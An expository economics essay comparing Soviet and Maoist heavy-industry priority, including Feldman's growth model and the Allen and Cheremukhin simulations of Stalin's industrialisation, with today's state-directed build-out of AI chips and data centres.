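# Soviet and Maoist heavy-industry priority as a precedent for state-directed AI computing power

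## What does it mean for a state to put capacity before consumption?

Heavy-industry priority is a policy of giving steel, fuel, power, machinery and similar branches first claim on a country's investment and materials, and leaving the rest to the branches that feed, clothe and house people. The Soviet Union followed this policy from the end of the 1920s. The People's Republic of China adopted it in 1952 and pushed it to an extreme between 1958 and about 1961. Leaders in both countries wanted industrial capacity partly for military strength, and they let households wait for the benefits. In the 2020s, governments have come to see computing power, the calculating capacity of the chips that train and run AI models, as a source of national strength too. It is an open question whether the older cases are any guide to the new one, and few works have examined it systematically.

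The policy rests on a distinction between producer goods, such as lathes, which people use to make other things, and consumer goods, such as shoes, which households wear out. Soviet statisticians divided industrial output along this line into group A and group B. *Official Soviet Data on Industrial Production* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) points out that the line was blurred in practice. Materials for making consumer goods belonged to group A, so leather would count in group A and the shoes made from it in group B. Weapons ought in principle to have gone into group B, since they produce nothing. Yet arms output in 1945 exceeded the whole of group B, so the statisticians must have been entering much of it elsewhere. In the official series, group A rose from about 39 per cent of industrial output in 1928 to 53 per cent in 1932 and 61 per cent in 1940. If group A included all the arms,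 removing them lowers the 1940 share to roughly 53 per cent, which would mean that the later part of the rise came more from weapons than from machines.

The investment rate is the share of national income that goes into building capacity instead of into consumption. Chinese and Soviet sources call it the accumulation rate. China's went from 24.9 per cent in 1957 to 43.8 per cent in 1959, according to figures that the economists An, Li and Yang (2001) cite in *China's Great Leap*. A higher rate need not mean that people consume less, because income may grow fast enough to raise both. The Soviet numbers show how the sum can come out. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2016), in *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941*, puts household consumption at four-fifths of national expenditure in 1913 and barely more than half in 1940, with output per head up by 50 per cent. A little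 over half of 150 is about 80, which is where households started. The gains of a generation had gone to investment and to government, the army included. (How consumption moved within the 1930s is in dispute.)

Besides setting the investment rate, a state must choose how to divide investment between machines that make cloth and machines that make more machines. In Robert Allen's model of the Soviet economy in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, the producer-goods sector takes back 7 per cent of its own output during the 1920s, and by the middle of the next decade it takes back 23 per cent.

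Industrial workers have to eat, and in a poor country peasants hold most of the food. Procurement here means the compulsory delivery of farm produce to the state at prices the state sets. In 1926, a Soviet farmer decided what his family would eat and sold the surplus. Ten years later, his collective farm had to deliver the state's quota before its members could share what was left.

The last term comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai. An enterprise has a soft budget constraint when it can expect the state to cover its losses, so cost does not limit what it demands. A steelworks in this position can keep hiring even when an extra worker brings in less than his wage. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, treats softness as a matter of degree, with the budget softer the more likely the firm thinks a rescue is. Subsidies, tax exemptions and easy credit can all soften it, and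 managers then usually pay less attention to prices and efficiency suffers. Kornai found the condition most extreme in socialist economies, though mixed economies have it too.

### From the New Economic Policy to the Great Leap Forward

The Bolsheviks first attempted a command economy in 1918, nationalising industry and requisitioning food. National output fell by two-fifths that year alone. In March 1921 Lenin retreated to the New Economic Policy (NEP), under which peasants paid a tax in kind and could sell the rest of their crop. Two months later the government allowed small and medium-sized private firms, as Baydakov and Mau recount in *Three attempts at market reform of the Soviet economy*. By 1927 the economy was back at its pre-war level. The state kept large-scale industry, the banks and foreign trade, but it had almost no control over farming. Small peasant farms made up more than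 98 per cent of the sown area, according to Harrison's *Primary Accumulation in the Soviet Transition* (1985).

This arrangement worked as long as peasants wanted to sell grain, which they did while there were goods to buy. By the late 1920s the state's investment programme was absorbing so much industrial capacity that manufactured consumer goods ran short, and peasants held on to their grain. In 1928 Stalin and other leaders travelled to the Urals and Siberia to take it by force, and in June 1929 the state reclaimed its legal monopoly of the grain trade. Historians date the end of NEP to 1928 or 1929. On Harrison's reading, the regime abandoned NEP to protect the investment programme.

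In April 1929 a party conference approved the first Five-Year Plan, which covered 1928 to 1932. *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* describes how the planners first fixed targets for electricity, steel and machine tools, then worked out the relations between branches from those targets. The plan promised to double national income and treble the output of investment goods, while also raising consumption per head by two-thirds.

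Collectivisation, the merging of family farms into collective ones that owed deliveries to the state, accompanied the plan and soon exceeded its target. The planners had meant to bring in at most one household in five, but collective farms had absorbed half of all family farms by early 1930. The share fell during a brief retreat, then rose to 90 per cent by 1936. Famine struck in 1932. Food supplies and living standards recovered in the middle of the decade, before rearmament drew resources away from both consumption and investment.

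China's leaders adopted the Soviet strategy in 1952 and began grouping peasant households into cooperatives the next year. The Great Leap Forward began on 1 January 1958, when the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, called on the country to catch up with Britain in fifteen years. Over the following months officials merged the cooperatives into 26,500 people's communes, the government recruited 16.4 million rural workers into the cities, and villagers built small furnaces of mud and brick to make iron. Grain output fell 15 per cent in 1959 and another 16 per cent in 1960, and one of the worst famines on record followed. The government cut procurement in 1960 and sent tens of millions of people back to the land. An and colleagues note that the harvest did not pass its 1957 level until 1966.

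### The chain of AI hardware

The production of computing power starts with toolmakers, which build the machines that deposit, etch, print and inspect layers of material on silicon. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA are leading suppliers, and only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Other firms provide the silicon wafers, gases and light-sensitive chemicals. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps, and describes the production process as more a network than a line.

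The tools go into a fab, a factory that makes chips. A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), usually takes three to five years to build. Most fabs belong to Asian companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. These companies make AI chips largely to the designs of American firms, especially Nvidia. AI chips are processors that do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run a model.

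An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers and mounted close to the processor to save energy. Fetching 64 bits of data from ordinary memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while the arithmetic takes very little. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the International Energy Agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that began in 2025 to last until at least the end of 2027. The companies that make it also make the memory in phones and laptops.

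Server makers build the finished chips into racks, which go into data centres, most of them owned by large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The same agency estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, for computing of every kind, and projects about 950 by 2030.

The number of suppliers varies greatly along the AI computing supply chain. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of suppliers' market shares and reaches 10,000 when there is only one supplier. Cloud computing scores 1,410, below the 1,800 at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. High-bandwidth memory, with three suppliers, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, scores 8,100, and leading-edge lithography scores 10,000.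 These concentrated stages are in different countries, so a government that wants the whole chain at home would have to build much of it from nothing.

Of these links, the toolmakers come closest to a steelworks, whose steel goes into machines, railways and more steelworks, and so expands the capacity to build further capacity. A lithography machine has no household use and serves only to equip a fab, much as Soviet machine-tool plants equipped engineering works. A fab is also heavy plant, slow and expensive to build, but little of what it makes goes back into building fabs. Its chips may end up in phones or in data centres, and only those in data centres add to computing power.

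The AI chip is harder to classify because it is a finished product for the fab but a machine for the data centre. National accountants face a similar problem with the data centre itself. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that spending on a data centre counts as investment, while the services it sells count partly as final consumption and partly as inputs to other industries. The data centre might therefore be better compared to a power station, which is durable plant whose output a household, a bank or an army can consume as soon as it is produced. A chatbot's answer to someone planning a holiday is as clearly a consumer good as a pair of shoes.

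### Orders, subsidies and private money

Heavy investment in one industry can have different causes. The state may order resources to be moved there, it may pay part of the cost, or private firms may be spending heavily on their own initiative. Investment statistics may not distinguish between these cases.

For the first case, Harrison usefully defines a command as an offer to buy that the seller cannot refuse. By 1917 government purchases came to nearly 40 per cent of national output in Britain, 50 per cent in France and 60 per cent in Germany, but even buying on that scale would not have amounted to command if suppliers had been free to decline or hold out for a better price. During the same war, Imperial Russia set grain quotas at low fixed prices, but the peasants would not sell and no one made them. The Bolsheviks kept the quotas and turned them into commands by adding violence. Wartime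 governments also used measures between free purchase and command, pressing reluctant firms by denying them materials and labour or by building state arsenals to compete with them.

A subsidy changes a firm's financial calculations but leaves the decision to the firm. Carpinelli and colleagues mention that some fabs in the United States have begun production with the help of public incentives under the Chips Act, and a company that disliked the terms could have turned the money down. A subsidy creates a soft budget constraint when managers come to expect more money if they overspend. A grant fixed in advance avoids this by leaving the firm to pay for its own overruns.

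The third case can show the most dramatic growth. American private investment in information technology grew at an annual rate of 36 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and 20 per cent in the second, while purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104 and 62 per cent. Growth this fast could occur in a wartime mobilisation, but here it came from private companies' spending decisions.

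One practical way to distinguish the cases is by what happens to a firm that refuses. Under command, it may lose its materials, its property or its managers' liberty. Under a subsidy scheme it forgoes the money, and in a private boom it risks falling behind its competitors. The burden also falls on different people. Under command, the state takes goods from whoever holds them, which in the Soviet and Chinese cases meant peasants above all. Taxpayers fund subsidies. Shareholders and lenders are the first to bear the risk of a private boom, although other buyers of the same chips or electricity may pay more. Programmes can mix these forms. An export ban is a command that forbids a sale without moving anything to a new use.

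### What an argument from precedent needs

An argument that the Soviet and Chinese drives foreshadow what will happen with AI hardware has to identify the same mechanism in both cases, not just similar outcomes. In the Soviet Union of the 1920s, heavy state investment led to empty shops, peasants then withheld grain, and the state seized it. A memory shortage in the 2020s may resemble the empty shops but have a different cause. Even in the Soviet case, causation is contested. Investment doubled as a share of output and about 30 per cent of the labour force left farming, but VoxEU's *Stalin and Soviet industrialisation* cautions that such figures do not prove that Stalin's policies were responsible. Proving that would require a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy.

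The conditions also have to be similar, at least those on which the mechanism depends, and these vary with the claim. China had roughly 2,100 calories of food per person per day in 1957, so a planner's error about the harvest could kill people. Anyone who predicts hardship from the AI build-out has to show how close to subsistence the people who bear its burden are living. That hardly matters for a prediction of wasted investment, which depends much more on whether enterprises expect someone else to cover their losses. State ownership of industry, isolation from foreign trade, and a large reserve of underemployed farm labour might also matter.

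Finally, anyone who draws the parallel should state in advance what would disprove it. For example, the claim might be that priority for AI will leave other users short of memory chips for as long as the policy lasts, as priority for steel left Soviet peasants short of cloth. The parallel would fail if high prices led manufacturers to build new fabs and, while the policy was still in force, supply to other users recovered within the three to five years that construction takes.

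## Why did Soviet planners put heavy industry first?

Most Western economists have explained the Soviet priority for steel and machinery as a way to grow fast. Households would have fewer goods for some years while the country built factories that would later supply more of everything. Others think that Stalin and his colleagues wanted the steel mainly for weapons. The early building programme looks much the same either way, since tank factories and shoe factories both need steel and machine tools to expand. The explanations differ over what the planners meant to produce afterwards.

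### Capital from the peasantry

The growth explanation usually begins with Evgeny Preobrazhensky, the leading economist of the Left Opposition, the party faction around Leon Trotsky. In *On Primary Socialist Accumulation*, Preobrazhensky (1926) argued that Soviet industry could not start small, as capitalism had. A handful of early capitalist workshops could undercut handicraft producers and expand out of their profits. Soviet industry had to match technically superior Western factories, and its branches depended on one another, so they had to modernise together. If they relied on their own savings, they might never catch up. He concluded that the state had to draw capital from outside the state sector, which in a country of small farms meant largely from peasants. He called this primary socialist accumulation, after the amassing of capital that, according to Marx, had to precede capitalist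 industry.

Preobrazhensky listed several ways to fund industrialisation, including taxes, railway freight rates, printing money and the state's monopoly of foreign trade. He saw particular advantages in using prices. Because the state owned nearly all large-scale industry, it could act as a monopolist and sell manufactures to peasants for more than an equal exchange would allow. Collecting this hidden tax would require "not a single kopek for special tax machinery". The state could collect it without raising prices. If the cost of making a length of cloth fell by ten kopeks and the state lowered the price by only four, it kept the other six. Workers bought cloth too, but the state could return their share in higher wages. Preobrazhensky said he expected the state to take more from small producers than capitalism had, though from incomes that industrialisation would have raised.

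Other economists thought Preobrazhensky had the order wrong. The economist Nicolas Spulber reconstructs the debate in *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth* and reports a calculation by Lev Shanin, whose work influenced the party's right wing. Shanin assumed that capital earned 15 per cent a year in farming and 6 per cent in industry. A hundred units left in farming would become 152 after three years, against 119 if the state moved them into industry at once, so the state would do better to industrialise later, from a larger base. Nikolai Bukharin, who came to lead the Right, did not want to delay heavy industry that long. But he agreed that taking less from the farms this year would leave more to take the next, and more customers for industry's goods. The party condemned Preobrazhensky's theory as a danger to the alliance between workers and peasants. According to Spulber (1964), in the chapter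 *Strategies of Economic Development*, Stalin then took over the Left's programme once he had defeated both wings.

Preobrazhensky's price mechanism worked only while peasants went on trading. When manufactured goods ran short, peasants kept their grain and the state turned to force. Harrison concludes that moving workers out of farming apparently did more for Soviet industrialisation than moving produce. The peasants' contribution therefore looks rather different from the one Preobrazhensky described, since migrants to steel towns supplied labour but still had to be fed.

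### Feldman's arithmetic

Preobrazhensky was mainly concerned with where the capital would come from, while Grigory Feldman, who worked at Gosplan, the state planning commission, asked how to divide it. Feldman (1928), in *National Income and Its Growth*, set out to find how much the mass of people could consume, and how fast this could grow, given the structure of the economy. He separated the capital that keeps consumption at its present level from the capital that expands capacity. His division differs slightly from the official one into groups A and B. Feldman counted cotton plantations and spinning mills on the consumption side, along with the weaving mills they supply, whereas a Soviet statistician would have classed raw cotton and yarn as producer goods.

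The model depends on machines having fixed uses. Nobody can build a rolling mill with a weaving loom, as Feldman put it, so a country that wants more investment next year needs machine-making factories this year. In a simplified version, let K1 be the capital in the producer-goods sector and v the capital needed for one unit of yearly output. The sector then makes I = K1/v of new equipment a year. A share g of this goes back into the sector, which therefore grows at the rate g/v. The rest goes to consumer-goods factories and raises consumption.

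Suppose that v is 3 in both sectors, nothing wears out, and growth is continuous. Feldman recast his model in continuous time in a sequel, *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth*. The country starts by making 10 units of equipment and 90 of consumer goods a year. If the planner allocates a tenth of new equipment to the producer-goods sector, both sectors grow at the same rate, and consumption after t years is 90e^(t/30). If the planner allocates half, the producer-goods sector grows five times as fast, and consumption is 90 + 10(e^(t/6) - 1).

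| Years from the start | Consumption if g = 0.1 | Consumption if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 106 | 103 |
| 10 | 126 | 133 |
| 15 | 148 | 202 |
| 20 | 175 | 360 |

If planners reinvest half of the equipment in making more equipment, consumption is lower for about 7.8 years and higher from then on. The shortfall never exceeds about 3.4 units, or some 3 per cent, and cumulative consumption catches up after eleven years. These figures, if correct, are a strong argument for building heavy industry before consumer-goods factories. But investment has to keep rising, from a tenth of national income at the start to about 44 per cent by year twenty on the faster path. Allen, who simulated the Soviet economy, attributes most of its rapid growth to the expansion of the producer-goods sector and to soft budget constraints.

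The result depends on several conditions, some of which Feldman stated himself. He assumed a closed economy. A country that can sell grain and buy machines abroad depends less on its own stock of rolling mills, which is why Bukharin thought farm exports could equip industry. Feldman also assumed that workers were available "in any quantity and composition". The Soviet Union had plenty of villagers but few people who could run a modern plant. Stalin (1931), in *The Tasks of Business Executives*, told a conference of industrial managers that output had risen by 25 per cent in 1930 instead of the promised 31 to 32 per cent, and blamed the managers' failure to master the work. In the example, each machine delivers its full output from the first day and lasts for ever. Waste, or machines idle for lack of parts, would raise v and delay the gain. Depreciation would have a similar effect, because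 some new equipment would only replace the old.

The remaining condition is political. The planner must let the other half of the equipment go to consumer-goods factories, year after year. Feldman wrote that expanding production for its own sake was "conceivable in a socialist economy only if it is temporary", with faster growth of consumption as the purpose. He recommended that planners first get more out of existing consumer-goods plants, for instance by running extra shifts, then do the same in producer-goods plants, and only then shift the balance of capital toward heavy industry. In a rough illustration, he considered how to double the growth of consumption from 8.1 to 16.2 per cent a year. Working the consumer-goods plants harder would require extra capital equal to 1.62 per cent of what that sector already had, compared with about 30 per cent for building up the producer-goods sector.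 The comparison understates the benefit of the larger investment, because working plants harder raises output once, while a larger producer-goods sector goes on raising it.

### The case for defence

In *The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization* (2013), the economist Vladimir Kontorovich doubts that Preobrazhenskii's or Feldman's theory had much to do with the policy. He starts from what Soviet leaders said they were doing. In December 1927 the Fifteenth Party Congress adopted directives for drawing up the first Five-Year Plan. In the first directive, the delegates asked planners to allow for a possible military attack and to give the most attention to the branches that would supply defence and keep the economy stable in wartime. Instructions on consumption and investment, the growth rate, foreign trade and farming came later. Within heavy industry, the delegates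 wanted the fastest growth in branches that would quickly add to the country's economic and military strength and help it withstand a blockade.

Stalin gave military reasons in three of his best-known speeches on industrialisation. Stalin (1928), in *Industrialisation of the country and the Right Deviation*, said that the country could not stay independent without an industrial base for defence, and recalled that Peter the Great had feverishly built mills and factories to supply his army. In 1931 he told managers that the pace must not slacken. He said that Mongols, Turks, Swedes, Poles, the British and French, and the Japanese had all beaten Russia because it was backward, and that it was now "fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries" and had ten years to catch up. Stalin (1933), in *The Results of the First Five-Year Plan*, listed creating the conditions for increasing defence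 capacity to the utmost among six tasks of the plan.

These speeches support Kontorovich less neatly than the directives do. In 1928 Stalin named the final victory of socialism before defence, and added a further reason, that farming needed modern equipment. In 1933 he put defence last of the six. Kontorovich answers that economic independence, another of the six, was a strategic aim as well, and that when Stalin defended the speed of the plan later in the same speech he dwelt on the danger of war. Kontorovich also thinks that socialism was much the easier goal. Private firms made less than a tenth of industrial output in 1927, and the police could deal with them. The party had once expected socialism to do away with money and markets, but by 1937 it had settled for a definition that allowed both. Aircraft engines allowed no such latitude, because foreign experts could compare them with their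 own and an enemy could test them in battle. (Kontorovich excepts collectivisation, which proved very hard to carry out.)

A politician who wants people to accept hardship has good reason to talk about enemies, so public speeches are imperfect evidence of motive. The historian Alec Nove suspected that Soviet leaders partly invented the foreign plots of the period. Stalin's 1928 remarks on when the country could slow its pace are perhaps more revealing. He said it could do so if its industry were already as advanced as Germany's, or if workers' governments in countries such as Germany and France could send it machines. Either condition would have made the country less exposed to hostile powers. He did not mention any level of consumption that would allow a slower pace.

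The growth explanation also requires that the economists' ideas reached the leadership, and Kontorovich finds no route by which they did. The congress adopted its priority for producer goods eleven months before Feldman published his article, and party meetings in 1925 and 1926 had already endorsed it in milder terms. Preobrazhensky set out his argument for heavy industry in 1927, so it had little time to shape that year's directives. He later criticised the first plan for investing too much, and his opponents accused him of wanting production for the sake of consumption. *The Military Origins of Soviet Industrialization* (Kontorovich 2015) again finds no support for crediting the strategy to either man. But the case for drawing capital from the peasants was in print by 1926, and Kontorovich expressly leaves open whether it influenced collectivisation.

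Planning officials' rejection of Feldman's method is further evidence against his influence. In another chapter, *Efficiency and the Rate of Growth*, Spulber describes how N. A. Kovalevskii proposed a long-term plan built on Feldman's equations. Officials turned it down because he wanted to start from relations between values, such as the ratio of capital to output, and they wanted to start from physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel. Meanwhile, in August 1928, the body that ran state industry proposed to raise heavy industry's output by 142 per cent over the plan and light industry's by 110 per cent. By December the figures were 221 and 130 per cent. Feldman's article appeared between the two drafts, but the timing proves little, because drafts of the overall industrial target had been rising since 1927.

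Still, a leader can want growth without having read growth theory. Kontorovich replies that growth makes no sense as a goal in itself, and that governments want it for something else, usually power or popular well-being. Since the industrialization drive was disastrous for well-being, he concludes that its purpose was power. That seems too quick to me, because he considers only those two purposes.

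Prestige is one plausible reason. The party had proclaimed in 1925 that it would overtake the leading capitalist economies, and Marx's theory implied that socialism should be more productive than capitalism. According to the encyclopedia entry *Economic Growth, Soviet*, the primary aim of rapid growth was to demonstrate that superiority. A government with this aim would have cared about total output whether or not it expected a war.

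Kontorovich's strongest evidence may be that governments with no interest in Marx's schemes also built up metals and machinery when they wanted armies. Meiji Japan developed heavy industry before light industry, almost entirely for military purposes. When Japan rearmed in the 1930s, its output of producer goods rose by 83 per cent between 1930 and 1936, while its output of consumer goods rose by 33 per cent. In Germany in the same decade, consumption stagnated while steel output and investment rose sharply. Stalin could have arrived at this policy without a growth model. He also remembered the First World War, when the Tsar's army ran short of shells and rifles and Russian industry lacked the metals and machine tools to make more.

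The same war may explain the treatment of the peasants. In *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime*, Harrison (2008) argues that the Stalinist command economy was a remedy for two weaknesses that had wrecked the Russian war effort: too little industrial capacity, and farmers who withdrew from trade with the towns. On this view, steelworks and compulsory grain deliveries were parts of one programme, because an army needs both weapons and food.

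Soviet leaders were open about defence, yet Western textbooks included little about it. Kontorovich found that one very detailed history of Soviet planning has index entries for macaroni and sausages but none for armaments. Secrecy cannot explain the omission of resolutions that had been published. He suggests that specialists on the Soviet economy, a small group within economics departments, did better professionally by writing about growth, which interested their colleagues, than about arms, which could make them look like Cold Warriors. He offers this as a hypothesis and admits that his evidence is indirect.

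Some economists considered the military explanation and rejected it. Alexander Erlich, whose 1960 book is the standard account of the industrialisation debate, pointed out that nothing in the international situation in 1927 and 1928 suggested imminent war. He added that if war had been close, a plan that threw the economy and society into turmoil would have left the country more vulnerable. Maurice Dobb denied that military considerations were a major motive, and Naum Jasny wrote that industrialisation was the only aim at the outset. According to Kontorovich, neither gave reasons, though both accepted that defence mattered more in the later plans.

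Erlich's objection works against the idea of an emergency programme. It is weaker if the government was preparing for a war ten or fifteen years away, because it could then accept disorder now in return for more steel later. Stalin's ten-year deadline fits that horizon. A military motive also need not be defensive. Kontorovich complains that writers who did mention the army tended to describe the Soviet Union as a passive victim, leaving out the possibility that its leaders wanted to help revolutions abroad or simply to be a great power. Given the directives and the foreign parallels, military strength was probably a leading aim from the start, alongside building socialism and outdoing capitalism. The growth models show how such a programme could eventually have benefited consumers, but they are poor evidence that anyone adopted it for that reason.

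### When would consumption be repaid?

The planners' motive determines where the second half of the equipment goes in Feldman's model. If the planner reinvests half in the producer-goods sector and sends the other half to arms factories instead of consumer-goods factories, with the same v of 3, the producer-goods sector grows exactly as before. Arms output reaches about 43 units a year after ten years and 270 after twenty. Consumption stays at 90, so households never come out ahead. For the first few years, an observer who saw only the steel figures could not tell the two programmes apart.

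Some Soviet economists set dates for higher consumption. Kovalevskii promised American levels within ten years and three times those levels within fifteen. These forecasts were wild, but anyone could later check whether they had come true. Stalin's ten-year deadline was for catching up with other countries, whose technology he said was "advancing by leaps and bounds". Meeting such a target depends partly on rivals, who may respond by building faster. The benefit of military capacity is also hard for households to see, because it lies in preventing defeats.

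This affects how one would judge any later drive for strategic capacity, including computing power. If a government justifies its data centres by the services they will bring to households and firms, people can ask when those services will arrive and who will be able to afford them, but a government that points to a rival's data centres has not said when other users will get their chips and electricity back.

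The share of producer goods in Soviet industrial output kept rising until 1986, when it reached 75.3 per cent, even though official policy from the early 1970s favoured bringing the growth rates of producer and consumer goods together. That figure includes materials for consumer goods and probably many weapons, and the output of consumer goods can grow even as their share falls. Still, the rise suggests that Soviet leaders kept putting off the switch on which Feldman's argument depended, from building capacity to using it for households.

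## What did Soviet industrialisation cost, and what did it gain?

In 1962 Alec Nove asked whether Stalin's policies had really been necessary for Russia to industrialise in the 1930s. Economists can study this question by building a model of the Soviet economy, changing one policy and seeing what happens to output and consumption. Two such models dominate the debate. In Robert Allen's model, priority for heavy industry left consumers as well as the state better off within about ten years. Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski find that Stalin's policies did little more than return the country to the economic path it had been on under the Tsars, after a decade of heavy losses.

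### Allen's simulation

Allen's model, which builds on Feldman's, lets him vary three policies: the share of producer goods used to make more producer goods, whether firms must cover their own costs (hard budgets) or not (soft budgets), and whether peasants sell their grain freely, as under the NEP, or deliver it at state prices. Actual output rose from 200.9 billion rubles in 1928 to 344.9 billion in 1939, at 1937 prices. The table gives the model's output for 1939 under each combination of policies.

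| Share of producer goods reinvested | Hard budgets, free grain trade | Soft budgets, free grain trade | Soft budgets, collectivised farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 240.6 | 284.8 | 270.1 |
| 12% | 252.8 | 303.6 | 293.5 |
| 17% | 268.6 | 324.0 | 321.6 |
| 23% | 290.3 | 348.3 | 364.6 |

Allen starts from the economy least like Stalin's, with little reinvestment and hard budgets. Its output is 240.6, which is no higher per head than in 1928. Raising the reinvested share to 23 per cent increases output by 21 per cent, to 290.3. Soft budgets increase it by another 20 per cent, to 348.3, and collectivisation by a further 5 per cent, to 364.6.

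These gains depend on idle labour in the villages. If everyone already has useful work, a steelworks must take people from other jobs, and the country loses what they would have produced there. Allen thinks Russian farms had far more people than they needed. He compared European Russia in 1913 with the Dakotas, Montana, Wyoming and the Canadian prairies around 1920, which have a similar climate. Grain yields per hectare and milk per cow differed little, but in the 1920s the average North American farm was eight times as large, and each worker produced much more. Machines explain part of the difference, but Allen thinks Russia had surplus farm labour even by the standards of traditional farming.

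Villagers who added almost nothing to the harvest could produce something in a factory, even if it was worth less than their wages. A profit-seeking owner would not have hired them, but a Soviet manager would, because he had an output target to meet and the state would cover his losses. The Soviet Union could therefore make more machines and more cloth at the same time until it ran out of these villagers, which Allen thinks happened around 1970.

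The table is weak evidence that collectivisation helped. Collectivisation adds 16 billion rubles to simulated output, which is less than the model's error, since the simulated total of 364.6 billion is nearly 20 billion above what the Soviet economy actually produced. The simulation without collectivisation is within 1 per cent of actual output. In the upper rows, collectivisation lowers output, by 5 per cent when firms reinvest little. It raises output only in the bottom row, presumably because driving people off the land is productive only if there are enough new factories to employ them.

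*The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) describes how low state prices cut farm incomes and made the towns more attractive, while deportations and terror drove out people who would otherwise have stayed on the farms. In the paper's simulations, collectivisation still reduced output, investment and consumption in the mid-1930s, and its benefits outweighed the damage only towards 1939.

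In the same lecture, the model with all the Soviet policies in place produces a non-farm capital stock of 343.9 billion rubles in 1939, against an actual 344.7 billion. If both sets of figures come from the same version of the model, it matches the capital stock closely but overestimates output. One possible reason is that Soviet farms and factories used their labour and equipment less efficiently than Allen assumed. His critics base their case mainly on productivity.

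### Working backwards from the data

In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013) divide the economy into farming and everything else, and compare it with a market that works perfectly. In such a market, people would move from farms to factories until moving one more worker no longer raised the value of output. Any gain that remains in the data must reflect some obstacle. Economists call the size of that gain a wedge, and it works like a tax on moving.

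For Tsarist Russia the labour wedge was enormous. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, a draft of their later journal article, put it at 11.5 on average between 1885 and 1913. One more factory worker, in other words, made goods worth 11.5 times as much to consumers as one more farm worker did. They split the wedge into three parts:

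(UM/UA) × (FM/FA) = [(UM/pM) / (UA/pA)] × [(pM·FM/wM) / (pA·FA/wA)] × [wM/wA]

M stands for industry, A for farming, U for the value to consumers of one more unit of a good, F for the extra output from one more worker, p for the price and w for the wage. Each bracket on the right would equal 1 in a perfect market. The first measures obstacles between shops and customers. The second compares workers' output with their pay, in industry relative to farming. The third is the wage gap between town and country.

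The wage gap averaged only 1.85, too little to explain why so few peasants became factory workers. The middle bracket averaged about 3, and a rough check on factory accounts gives a similar answer. In 1913 Russian factories added 3 billion rubles of value and employed 2.3 million people at an average of 257 rubles a year. Wages were therefore less than a fifth of value added, where 60 to 70 per cent would be normal. Cheremukhin and colleagues take this as a sign of monopoly. Cartels controlled much of Russian heavy industry, and cartels raise profits by producing less, so they hire fewer people.

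Soviet planners gave managers output targets instead. By 1935 the middle bracket had fallen to about 1, and in the model this accounts for nearly all of the shift out of farming, which lost 25 percentage points of its share of the workforce between 1928 and 1939. The explanation is not far from Allen's. In both models the Soviet economy grew because factories took on people whom a profit-seeking owner would have turned away. (Military spending explains little of the growth, about 0.3 percentage points a year, but this counts only direct purchases, and a steelworks built with war in mind would not appear in it.)

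The two sides disagree about efficiency. The 2013 paper estimates that total factor productivity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 19 per cent in farming between 1928 and 1932 and by 33 per cent in the rest of the economy between 1928 and 1933. By 1940 productivity in farming was back on its pre-1914 trend, but in industry it was still well below. The state had seized grain, exiled many of the most capable farmers and provoked peasants into slaughtering their animals, including the horses that pulled the ploughs. Factories had to absorb millions of untrained recruits and divert resources into tractors to replace the horses, while the police arrested engineers. Output per head grew by 4.4 per cent a year between 1928 and 1939. In the 2014 accounts, better use of labour added 5.3 percentage points to that growth rate, and falling productivity outside farming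 subtracted 2.9.

This seems to conflict with figures in Allen's lecture that show Soviet productivity rising by 1.7 per cent a year from 1928 to 1940. Both could be right, because his figures cover the whole economy. In 1928 farming employed 87 per cent of the workforce but produced 48 per cent of output, so the average worker outside farming produced about seven times as much as the average farm worker. In Broadstreet's interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Guriev calculates that moving a fifth of the workforce out of farming would have raised output by 69 per cent if nothing else had changed. A gain that large means national productivity can rise even while productivity falls in both sectors. A more careful industrialisation might have achieved this gain without lowering productivity in either sector.

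### Twenty-four per cent worse off, then sixteen per cent better

The 2013 paper also estimates the effect on consumers by comparing the Soviet economy with a simulated one in which every obstacle of the Tsarist period stayed at its average level. From 1928 to 1940, Stalin's policies were equivalent to consuming 24 per cent less in each year. The generation born in 1940 gained the equivalent of about 16 per cent of lifetime consumption, because there were fewer obstacles to investment and to moving into industry. A hypothetical consumer born in 1928 who lived for ever would have been 1 per cent worse off.

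Some of the 24 per cent loss has little to do with Stalin. The world war, the revolution and the civil war left the country with much less capital in 1928 than it would otherwise have had, and according to a footnote this shortfall accounts for a loss of 14 per cent of consumption. If the effects simply add up, events after 1928 account for about 10 per cent. The later gain is also uncertain, because the simulation leaves out the Second World War.

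The 1 per cent figure depends on how much weight future consumption gets. The 2014 draft values each year's consumption at 96 per cent of the year before. The first thirteen years therefore carry about two-fifths of the total weight, and a heavy early loss roughly cancels a smaller permanent gain, though people who died in 1933 received none of that gain. A consumer who gave the future more weight would come out ahead, and one who gave it less would be further behind.

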